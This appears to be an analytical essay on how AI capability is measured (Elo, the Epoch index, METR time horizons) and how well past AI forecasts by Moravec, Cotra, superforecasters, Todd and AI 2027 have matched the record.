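| Scale | Everyday example | Changes that keep the meaning | Claims it supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
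| Ordinal | Finishing places in a race | Any stretching that keeps the order | Better, worse |
| Interval | Degrees Celsius | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant | A bigger gain, faster progress, acceleration |
| Ratio | Length, weight, kelvins | Multiplying by a positive constant | Twice as much, exponential growth |

A runner who finishes a race 30th, 20th and 10th in successive years moves up ten places each time. But her time may have improved by a minute and then by a second, or the other way round, so we can't tell from her places whether her progress sped up.

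Celsius readings can show that warming accelerated, but not that the temperature doubled. Suppose a pan of water warms from 10°C to 20°C in one minute and to 40°C in the next. In Fahrenheit the readings are 50, 68 and 104. The second rise is twice the first on both scales, so the warming accelerated. But the Celsius reading doubled each minute and the Fahrenheit reading didn't, because the scales have different zero points. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, the temperature rose by 4% and then by 7%.

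Some companies' safety policies also depend on whether progress is measured in minutes or in doublings. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes thresholds based on how much faster AI is improving than its earlier trend, which Anthropic sets at a doubling of the rate. If METR's time horizon doubles every 131 days, the number of minutes it gains per day also doubles every 131 days. Ordinary progress would therefore cross a threshold based on minutes gained per day within months, but would never cross one based on the rate of doubling.

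Whether growth in ability is faster than exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, considers an AI whose capability A grows at a rate of A log A as it improves itself, which makes A grow double exponentially. The same growth is exponential if ability is measured by log A, and linear if it is measured by log log A.

### Test scores and winning odds

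A benchmark score measures the number of questions answered correctly on a ratio scale, so a score of 20% means twice as many correct answers as 10%. But the score could relate to ability in almost any way. For example, an autopilot that works 99% of the time is useless, so nearly all the value lies in the last fraction of a percent. For an AI that makes scientific discoveries, any success rate above zero might be transformative, and further improvement would matter less.

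Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* uses FrontierMath as an example. A model that solves 60 more of the benchmark's 300 problems gains 20 percentage points. The model may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have acquired one skill that all 60 problems needed, and someone would have to look at the problems to tell which.

Game ratings have better-defined units. Elo ratings are based on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every player a strength. The odds of one player beating another are the ratio of their strengths. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* compares this to drawing the winner's ticket from a hat, where each player puts in tickets in proportion to their strength. Strength has a true zero, at which a player always loses, and doubling it doubles the odds of winning against anyone. An Elo rating is the logarithm of this strength, scaled so that a tenfold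 increase in strength adds 400 points.

The same progress can therefore be linear on one scale and exponential on another. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year for decades, so their ratings rose linearly while their strength grew exponentially, by 33% a year. In the Hex experiments, a program with twice its opponent's training compute had odds of about two to one of winning, so strength was proportional to compute and the rating rose with the logarithm of compute.

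These measure the odds of winning, but little else. The best chess programs never lose to people, yet few would call them infinitely better at chess. They win partly by avoiding the clear mistakes that people make. The odds also depend on the game, since luck decides more football matches than tennis matches. A model that beats another in 999 of 1,000 programming contests isn't necessarily a thousand times better at programming.

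The model behind Elo ratings is also approximate. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) reports that most of the games it examined depart significantly from the model's assumptions, although Elo often still does better than more complex rating systems.

### The spacing of the Epoch index

The Epoch index works much like Elo, with benchmarks as the opponents. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not change linearly with the index.

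The benchmark scores can't confirm that the scale is linear. The index predicts a score of σ(α(C − D)) from a model's capability C and a benchmark's difficulty D. Now write S for e^C and R for e^D. The same prediction becomes:

expected score = 1/(1 + (R/S)^α)

Both scales predict exactly the same scores, but equal steps in C correspond to equal ratios in S. The best models gained 0.55 a year in the original paper's units, which is an improvement of 73% a year on the new scale. No set of benchmark results could be evidence for one description over the other.

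Researchers disagree about whether such scores form an interval scale. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* gives a capability score of this type as an example of one. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) cites the opposing view that any stretching of the scale that keeps the order produces an equally valid model. The second view seems right for forecasting, because there are no intervals until someone chooses how capability enters the formula.

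Ho and colleagues chose an S-shaped curve mainly for simplicity. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits their data about equally well. Lewis thinks the choice between the curves has little effect on the overall picture, because the index has a correlation of 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models. But a ranking is a poor measure of how fast models improve. If Anthropic released one excellent model in January, the top rank would rise by one, whereas reaching the same model through 100 small releases over the same period would raise it by 100.

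A more serious assumption is that all benchmarks have curves of the same shape, differing only in position and slope. There is no obvious reason why chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks should all relate to general ability in the same way. Statisticians can drop the assumption, but then the method can only rank the models.

An index point has no fixed meaning even in terms of scores, because the slopes differ between benchmarks. One point raises a model's odds of success by about 23% on ARC-AGI and about 8% on WeirdML. If all the slopes were equal, each point would raise the odds by the same factor on every benchmark, which would make it a proper unit of success at answering benchmark questions, rather than of ability.

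Ho and colleagues estimated that the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the index might be twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but many people had found the later step less impressive. They suggested that the many releases in between had made the change less noticeable, or that sparse data had made the estimates for older models unreliable. Lewis attributes the spacing to the modelling assumptions, and so sees no reason to expect it to match people's impressions.

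A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* argues that if AI progress is linear, the index is much more likely than the logarithm of the time horizon to show it, because the index uses more data and more varied data. More varied data should make the index a better guide to which models are generally capable, but it doesn't ensure that equal steps on the index mean equal gains in ability.

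### Prediction loss and time horizons

Prediction loss has a true zero and, unlike an exam score, doesn't depend on anyone's choice of test questions. Lewis compares it to human reaction time, which also has proper units and is weakly related to intelligence. Someone who reacts twice as fast isn't twice as clever. The loss of OpenAI's models fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and by another 0.15 before they began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, but we can't infer from this that the later gain in ability was about twice as large. Effective compute has the same limitation, because a tenfold gain in efficiency needn't make a model ten times as capable.

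Time horizons seem more promising because they are measured in hours of human work, a familiar quantity with a true zero. But their exponential growth largely disappears if we instead plot the share of METR's tasks that each model completes. That share has risen roughly linearly, with a bend in 2024, and each gain of about six percentage points corresponds to one doubling of the horizon.

The two graphs match because METR's formula uses the logarithm of task length. When every model attempts every task, a model's total score almost determines the value the formula gives it. The exponential still has an empirical basis, because METR measured how long the tasks take people. Lewis suggests that it may come from the way people work, with the time a task takes growing exponentially as it gets harder for the person doing it.

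Some evidence suggests that the exponential growth in AI's time horizons could reflect steady gains in ability. Psychologists find that a more able person finishes a task in a fraction of the time others take, rather than a fixed amount of time sooner. METR found the same pattern when maintainers of its code finished tasks many times faster than contractors. A mathematics student might solve in an afternoon what would take a novice months of study, but we wouldn't usually say that the student is hundreds of times better at mathematics. If steady gains in ability let people finish exponentially harder tasks in the same time, the same could be true of AI.

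The 50% horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. If every added minute represented the same gain in ability, this one update in early 2026, which added 426 minutes, would have advanced AI more than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

| Measure | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Gain | Gain relative to earlier progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% horizon | 293 minutes | 719 minutes | 426 minutes | 145% of everything before |
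| 80% horizon | 49 minutes | 70 minutes | 21 minutes | 43% of everything before |
| Doublings of the 50% horizon since GPT-2 | 13.1 | 14.4 | 1.3 | 10% |
| Epoch index | 150 | 155 | 5 | 9% of the rise since LLaMA-7B |

Lewis concedes that this may be unfair, because Opus 4.6 was above the trend and its time horizon is very uncertain. But less extreme cases give similar results. Measured in minutes, the time horizon grew about 30 times as much from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as it did from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

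Anything that doubles regularly has this property. A company whose sales double every year sells more this year than in all previous years combined, and there is nothing absurd about that. The example is therefore an objection to treating twice the horizon as twice the ability, not to using time horizons to measure how long a task an AI can do. Vaintrob is less concerned about time horizons because they estimate a real quantity directly, which is compatible with Lewis's argument as long as nobody treats that quantity as ability itself.

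### Did AI speed up in 2024, or did the tests change?

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the index to April 2024 and describes it as consistent with a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons in October 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that the index rises by 14 points a year for the best reasoning models, compared with six for the best non-reasoning models. Lewis suggests that a similar change in the tests may have caused both accelerations, which would make the agreement between the two measures weaker evidence of faster gains in ability.

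Suppose models steadily gain two points a year in recalling facts and ten in reasoning. An index that gives recall three quarters of the weight rises by four points a year. If new tests then give reasoning three quarters of the weight, the index rises by eight. The rate of progress appears to double, although the models are improving exactly as before. The Epoch index isn't a simple weighted average, but its mix of benchmarks does influence what it measures.

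The mix of benchmarks did change. Most of the many released from 2024 onwards test mathematics, programming or multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models. They also separate models more sharply, with slopes on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier benchmarks, or twice as steep without the penalty that Epoch AI's method applies to extreme values.

METR's suite similarly joins two sets of tasks, with single-step tasks making up most of the easiest quarter and HCAST tasks most of the rest. The raw score starts to rise faster at about 25%, near the point where one set ends and the other begins. HCAST tasks should separate models more sharply because errors accumulate over their many steps.

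The join also explains why a model can score worse after becoming more reliable on short tasks. Editing the data so that Opus 4.6 passes all the short tasks it failed lowers its 50% horizon by about a quarter. The fitted curve no longer has to allow for failures on easy tasks, so it becomes steeper and drops through 50% at a shorter task length.

One of Epoch AI's four measures, based on WeirdML, shows no acceleration. This fits Lewis's explanation, because WeirdML is a single test with a gentle slope, so a changing mix of tests couldn't create the appearance of acceleration. Epoch AI's explanation is that WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in recent reinforcement learning. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes an acceleration hard to detect.

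Lewis calls the case far from conclusive. The steeper slopes would also appear if the index were correcting properly for sharper tests. Most of the models tested are recent, so older benchmarks may seem to have gentle slopes only because these models score near the top. Lewis also chose the 2024 dividing line by hand, looked up some missing release dates online, and didn't refit the index on earlier or later benchmarks alone.

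In Epoch AI's data, the record score for models without long reasoning rose by 2.6 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then by 8.8 points in the nine and a half months to GPT-4.5. Long reasoning can't explain the faster rise, since none of these models used it. A change in the tests could, but so could better training, and GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points.

Reasoning models probably did bring a real improvement, at least in mathematics and programming. But the index and the horizons support each other less than they seem to, and neither shows that progress sped up as much in other areas. A useful test would be to refit the index using only benchmarks older than the models they score. If the acceleration disappeared, Lewis's explanation would become much stronger.

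### Gaps between the measures

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from public data but ended up auditing the data instead. Only seven of the 62 systems have both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. All 35 systems whose weights anyone can download have a compute estimate but no horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 have a horizon, but most of those lack a compute estimate.

Seven systems are too few to establish how much a given increase in compute lengthens the horizon, and they come from a limited period. Developers decide what to disclose and have disclosed less about their newest models, so the figures are not missing at random.

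Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 (73%) come from a single source, METR's current suite. Any flaw in its tasks or human completion times would affect all 52, so they aren't independent confirmations. Costa calculates that the 71 results are more concentrated than if two sources had each supplied half of them.

A new version of a test can change the spacing between scores as well as their level. For seven systems measured on both versions of METR's suite, each doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). At that rate, a tenfold gap between two models on the old version becomes about a 16-fold gap on the new one. A forecaster therefore can't join the two series by multiplying all the old horizons by a constant. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* notes that METR removed flawed tasks as well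 as adding longer ones.

Costa also compared six systems on the broad exam MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. On a logistic scale like that of the Epoch index, the slope relating the two sets of scores is 0.98, close to 1, so MMLU-Pro looks like MMLU with a constant added to its difficulty. The slope is 1.31 on raw percentages and 1.98 on the logarithms of the scores. Whether the tests differ only by a constant therefore depends on the scale, so Lewis's problem also appears in this small set of real data.

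These comparisons include too few systems to be precise. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% change in spacing would take about 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions. Costa chose the 62 systems for their importance and for the planned compute analysis, so the percentages describe this sample and not AI research as a whole.

### What a forecaster can still use

Most of these problems don't affect rankings, because stretching a scale doesn't change the order of the models on it. A model that scores much higher across many tests is probably better. When scores are close, the order is less certain, since a different mix of tests can reverse it. A ranking alone also can't show how soon the next improvement will come.

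Forecasters can also predict concrete results, such as a model completing half of METR's month-long tasks by a given date. Anyone can check such a prediction without agreeing on a unit of ability. But the forecaster still has to choose a scale on which to extend the trend, and that choice can move the date by years. A straight line through the time horizons of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in minutes reaches a working month in mid-2030, while a straight line through the logarithms of those horizons reaches it in September 2026.

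Two models are too few to forecast from, but a longer record can show which scale has given the straighter line. For horizons, that is clearly the logarithmic scale. A forecast needs a regular trend more than true units, so Lewis's argument weakens dated predictions less than it weakens claims about how fast ability is growing. It still leaves open whether the chosen result means what the forecaster hopes. Lewis warns that setting a threshold, such as a month-long task, can hide that question instead of answering it.

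Economic quantities have real units, and most people care about them directly. A doubling of unemployment is easier to interpret than an index score of 300. The amount customers will pay to upgrade shows how much they value a better model, though not how much more capable it is.

Economic trends can still mislead. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* reports that Anthropic's revenue tripled in one quarter of 2026, a rate that would multiply it about 80-fold in a year. If that growth continued to the end of the year, revenue would reach roughly $800 billion a year, which even the author thought it would be foolish to predict. Revenue also depends on prices, competition and how quickly customers adopt a product. Effects on the wider economy can come long after the capability. While METR's horizon rose from about one hour to five, its studies of software engineers found changes in productivity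 ranging from a 20% loss to a 20% gain.

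## How accurate have forecasts built on these measures been?

A forecaster who uses a measure to predict a date can be wrong about how fast the measure grows, what level counts as human, or whether the expected ability appears at that level. Growth is the easiest to check, because records of prices and test scores exist long before anyone agrees that machines have matched people. Hardware forecasts have the longest record, about fifty years.

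### The hardware came without the intelligence

In 1974 Moravec suggested connecting a million of Intel's new single-chip computers to reach 10¹² operations a second. *Robot Predictions Evolution* recalls that he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could do it in about ten years for a few billion dollars, but nobody tried. By the end of the 1970s he expected a supercomputer to reach that speed in about 20 years, which was nearly right.

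The table compares his later forecasts, and Bostrom's, with the dates when hardware reached each speed.

| Threshold (operations per second) | Forecaster | Expected | Reached | AI at about that time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹², supercomputer | Moravec, late 1970s | About 2000 | By 1997 | Deep Blue beat the world chess champion |
| 10¹³, supercomputer | Moravec, 1988 | 2010 | Early 2000s | Robot vehicles were learning to navigate by sight |
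| 10¹⁴, supercomputer | Bostrom, 1998 | 2004–2008 | 2005 | No dramatic breakthrough in general AI |
| 10¹³ for $10,000 | Moravec, mid-1980s | 2020 or 2030 | About 2009 | The best program of 2010 mislabelled 28% of photographs |
| 10¹⁷, supercomputer | Bostrom, 1998 | 2015–2024 | By 2020 | GPT-3 could do many language tasks |
| 10¹⁴ for $1,000 | Moravec, 1998 | 2020s | About 2026 | Agents completed some software tasks that take people two working days |

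By Moravec's own account, the hardware he forecast in 1988 arrived well before 2008, the date Astral Codex Ten gives. Several supercomputers exceeded 10¹³ operations a second by the early 2000s, and in 2004 Virginia Tech built one from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million.

Moravec pointed out that robotics researchers couldn't use those machines, which might explain why robots hadn't benefited. But that explanation doesn't apply from about 2009, when a hobbyist could buy that speed in graphics cards and programs still couldn't reliably label a photograph.

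Moravec's 1998 forecast was most accurate about the growth of computing power per dollar. At estimated 2026 prices, $1,000 buys chips that run at between 2.4 × 10¹³ and 3.2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, up from about 10⁸ in 1998, which is a doubling every 16 to 19 months. A doubling time of 18 months, which gives a forecast date of 2028, looks about right, though the 12-month doubling that Moravec saw in the late 1990s didn't last.

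AI has become far more capable in the same decade, but developers achieved this with training runs of around 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take a 10¹⁴ FLOP/s machine about 30,000 years. This progress therefore doesn't show that Moravec's threshold was right. His date may turn out to be accurate even though his reasoning left out most of the computing.

Kurzweil's forecasts have had mixed results. According to Astral Codex Ten, he predicted in 2001 that human-level AI would arrive in 2023, which was too early by most definitions. His threshold of 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second is still 60 to 800 times more than $1,000 can buy. His forecast that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 looks much better, since GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version in 2025, though someone who wants a longer conversation with expert judges could still call it undecided. Shane Legg's forecast of human-level AI between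 2025 and 2028 remains open, and whether it proves correct will depend on the definition.

### Cotra's inputs against the record

Cotra's 2020 forecast is easier to score because she published a separate projection for each input.

| Input | Cotra's projection | Record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest training run in 2025 | About 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Cost of that run | $1 billion | About $400 million for GPT-4.5 |
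| Yearly growth in spending to 2025 | 2.6-fold to 3.5-fold | About 2.5-fold |
| Price of computing halves every | 2.5 years | 1.5 to 2.3 years |
| Computing needed for a fixed result halves every | 2 to 3 years | 6 to 8 months |

The projected size of the largest run is her budget of $1 billion multiplied by the 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP she assumed a dollar would buy by 2025. Her range for growth in spending is measured from her guess, quoted by Hadshar, that the largest unpublished run of 2020 cost $2 million to $8 million. The recorded growth in spending and fall in prices come from Crox's *Takeoff speeds update*, which checks Davidson's extension of her model.

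Cotra got spending and hardware nearly right, at a time when $1 billion for a single training run sounded absurd to many people. Her spending figure was high compared with the cost of GPT-4.5, but she was forecasting what a developer could afford. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, so it could have paid for a larger run.

Algorithmic progress has been far faster than she forecast. Her rate implies a gain of 4 to 8 times from 2020 to 2026, while the estimates for language models collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) imply a gain of 500 to 4,000 times. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds an even faster gain of 16 to 60 times a year between 2023 and 2025, based on the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute. That analysis includes improvements made after pretraining,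 which the older estimates mostly left out.

Astral Codex Ten blames Cotra's reliance on the image-classifier study. Later research found that the measured rate of progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching a 2012 classifier had become an easy task. Cotra then assumed an even slower rate for transformative AI, but someone else could have assumed a faster one for equally sensible reasons.

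This error alone explains much of the difference between Cotra's date and today's forecasts. Her medium-horizon training run becomes affordable in about 2044 at her rates, but in about 2033 if algorithmic progress halves the computing needed every eight months and everything else stays the same. Cotra also capped the total gain from better algorithms, and applying the highest cap she used for any anchor moves the 2033 date to about 2036.

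Crox's judgement about what AI could already do moved the forecast date of full automation more than corrected growth rates did, although Astral Codex Ten credits the growth rates for Crox's date of 2030. Updating the measured inputs alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also estimated that AI systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and that change alone moved the date to 2032. The two changes together gave late 2028, and the average across Crox's scenarios was 2030. Crox admits that the estimate of what AI could already do is hard to base on data.

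It is still mostly unknown whether Cotra's thresholds were right. If efficiency has risen 500-fold since 2020, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is above the median of her lifetime anchor (10²⁸) and below the medians of all her other anchors. AI hasn't raised economic growth to anything like 30% a year, so the lifetime anchor looks too low. The test isn't quite fair, because she allowed that anchor only a tenfold gain from better algorithms.

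Alexander also thinks METR's results rule out the short-horizon anchor, since AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and isn't yet transformative. He seems to confuse two kinds of horizon. Cotra's is the length of a trial during training, while METR's is the length of a task the finished model can do. A model could learn from short trials and still complete long tasks.

### Forecasts of test scores

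The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the best-documented test of forecasters on AI benchmarks. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to what happened. MATH consists of competition problems, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

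| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on these four questions, but the two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38. Neither group was pessimistic about technology in general, since both expected far more progress on climate technology than there was. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

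Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the medians didn't beat the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which favours simple rules. Still, anyone who claims that a complicated model has forecast well ought to show that it did better than extending the trend in a straight line.

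Forecasts made only a year ahead have done much better. At the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly readers of a newsletter about AI, predicted the best scores at the end of the year. Epoch AI published the results:

| Measure | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
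| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecast for FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 had already scored 24% by the time many people answered. These forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half, even though they expected faster progress than almost anyone. An outdated starting figure explains only part of that error. The forecasters also overestimated how much the public would worry about AI.

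Forecasters can easily underestimate future benchmark scores when current ones are low, because scores follow an S-curve. If each step of progress doubles the odds of solving a problem, a score of 2% rises to 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40% and then 57%. A forecaster who sees the first few steps and adds a few points for each later one will predict a final score that is far too low.

### Who underestimated progress?

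Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, found that mistake among others in his own forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. His rule is that whatever the company heads expect in six months will take six to 18 months.

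The largest errors were in mathematics. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was faster progress than most of his forecasting panel expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd also cites results from AI Impacts' 2024 survey, released in September 2026, in which the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that forecast. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

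His other main cases are less extreme:

- Most of the panel expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview reached about that in April, though its interval is so wide that the forecasters may have been too slow by more than eight months, or by less.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it passed $100 billion by July.
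- Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025. The figure was 5.7%.

Epoch AI's and METR's records support Todd on FrontierMath in 2025 and on time horizons. The pattern holds for benchmarks, revenue and mathematics, but "almost everyone" is too broad, because earlier forecasts and other measures have a mixed record. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at a 2016 survey in which 352 researchers gave dates for 32 milestones, and judged the dates "just right" overall. Open Philanthropy analysed forecasts from a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes and found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing and in the number of papers and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

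AI's effects on the economy have generally been smaller than technologists feared or hoped. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large change in economic output or employment by now, though some company leaders expected one. The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* reports that OpenAI's chief executive admits AI has eliminated fewer entry-level office jobs than he expected.

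Much of the underestimation probably arose because progress sped up in 2024 and, as Todd recalls, nobody could tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last. He often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so extending it would have given more accurate forecasts, as in the tournament.

### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027. It contains enough numbers to be graded like a forecast. The AI Futures Project compares each quantity's actual change with its change in the story over the same period. A pace of 65% means that progress that took 65 days in the story took 100 days in reality.

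AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as AI 2027 had predicted. In that scenario, the move from automated coding to superintelligence starts about 21 months after publication and takes about 12 months. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they adjusted the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

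The headline figure depends on the choice of averaging method, and the results differ by almost 20 points. Seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing, and counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* prefers its lower headline figure, for the good reason that the authors were less uncertain about how much computing there would be than about what it would achieve.

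In August 2026 the AI Futures Project regraded the scenario and got 70% to 90%. It had dropped some older predictions, including mid-2025 benchmarks, so part of the rise comes from grading a different set of predictions. Revenue had exceeded the scenario's forecast. Todd notes that the scenario's leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The prediction that the public would care much more about AI had failed, at least on the survey used to grade it, and China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort.

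The speed-up that AI gives to research was one of the slowest-moving quantities in the August grading. Part of the shortfall arose because the authors had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's start. Three months later, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the same kind of measure five months ahead of the scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of this below 4%.

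The world can be behind the scenario on ability and ahead of it on acceleration, because ability is a level and acceleration is a rate. But such a large change in three months shows how little anyone knew about the acceleration in August. The November figure also depends on METR's largely redacted evidence from a single company.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about task length. By late 2026, the AI in the scenario completes coding tasks that would take a person months. Naam calculates that this is more than 100 times too optimistic for real work at OpenAI and Google.

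The comparison is inexact because the scenario uses METR's kind of hours and warned that real work could be very different. Naam's figures are therefore better evidence about whether useful ability follows from a long time horizon than about how fast the horizon grew. Growth on the benchmark is hard to check now that models have outgrown METR's old suite. Naam cites an estimate by Todd, based on Anthropic's capability index, that the best models can manage tasks of 30 to 40 hours, which is still only about a tenth of two working months.

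The scenario described what its authors considered the single most likely course of events, not the middle of their expectations, so slower progress than it described doesn't in itself mean their forecast failed. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than the December 2028 given by the group's model, because he added time for unknown problems. That looked sensible on the record up to August 2026.

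### The trouble with scorecards

Nearly all these results come from a few years and one technology, so they amount to far fewer independent tests than they seem to. Better language models produced all four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament, so the superforecasters' one large mistake about language models was counted four times. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and one in 500 by the experts'.

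People also tend to remember the forecasts that came close. Moravec gave at least four dates over 25 years, and people approvingly quote the one that now looks best. Even a good date may mean little if forecasters habitually choose dates a few decades away. Yudkowsky calls this habit Platt's law, after the writer Charles Platt, who joked that strong AI is always 30 years off. Astral Codex Ten reports that the researcher Matthew Barnett tested the law on past forecasts. A line fitted to all of them didn't match it well. Without the forecasts for dates after 2100, the median was 25 years away, which is closer to the law, but excluding the forecasts that fit a theory worst usually makes the theory look more accurate.

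A scorecard's result can depend on which forecasts it includes. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 public predictions that it considers the loudest. By August, it had settled five and marked only one as correct, the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete. Todd looked at much the same period and found that people had expected too little from AI. Both findings can be right, because a list of the loudest predictions favors bold claims by famous people over a panel's median forecast.

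Loose wording lets two graders reach different verdicts on nearly the same claim. The Ledger marks Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss. *AI 2027* had described AI in 2025 as working more like employees, and its authors graded that passage as fairly accurate. Both grades are honest, since programmers were handing agents work that took hours, but few companies had anything they would call an AI employee.

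Even people who forecast the near future perfectly might be little better than others at predicting when machines will match humans. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their views about risks by 2100. The next large set of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Relying on one philosopher's judgment is unusual, but it avoids a dispute over the definition of AGI.
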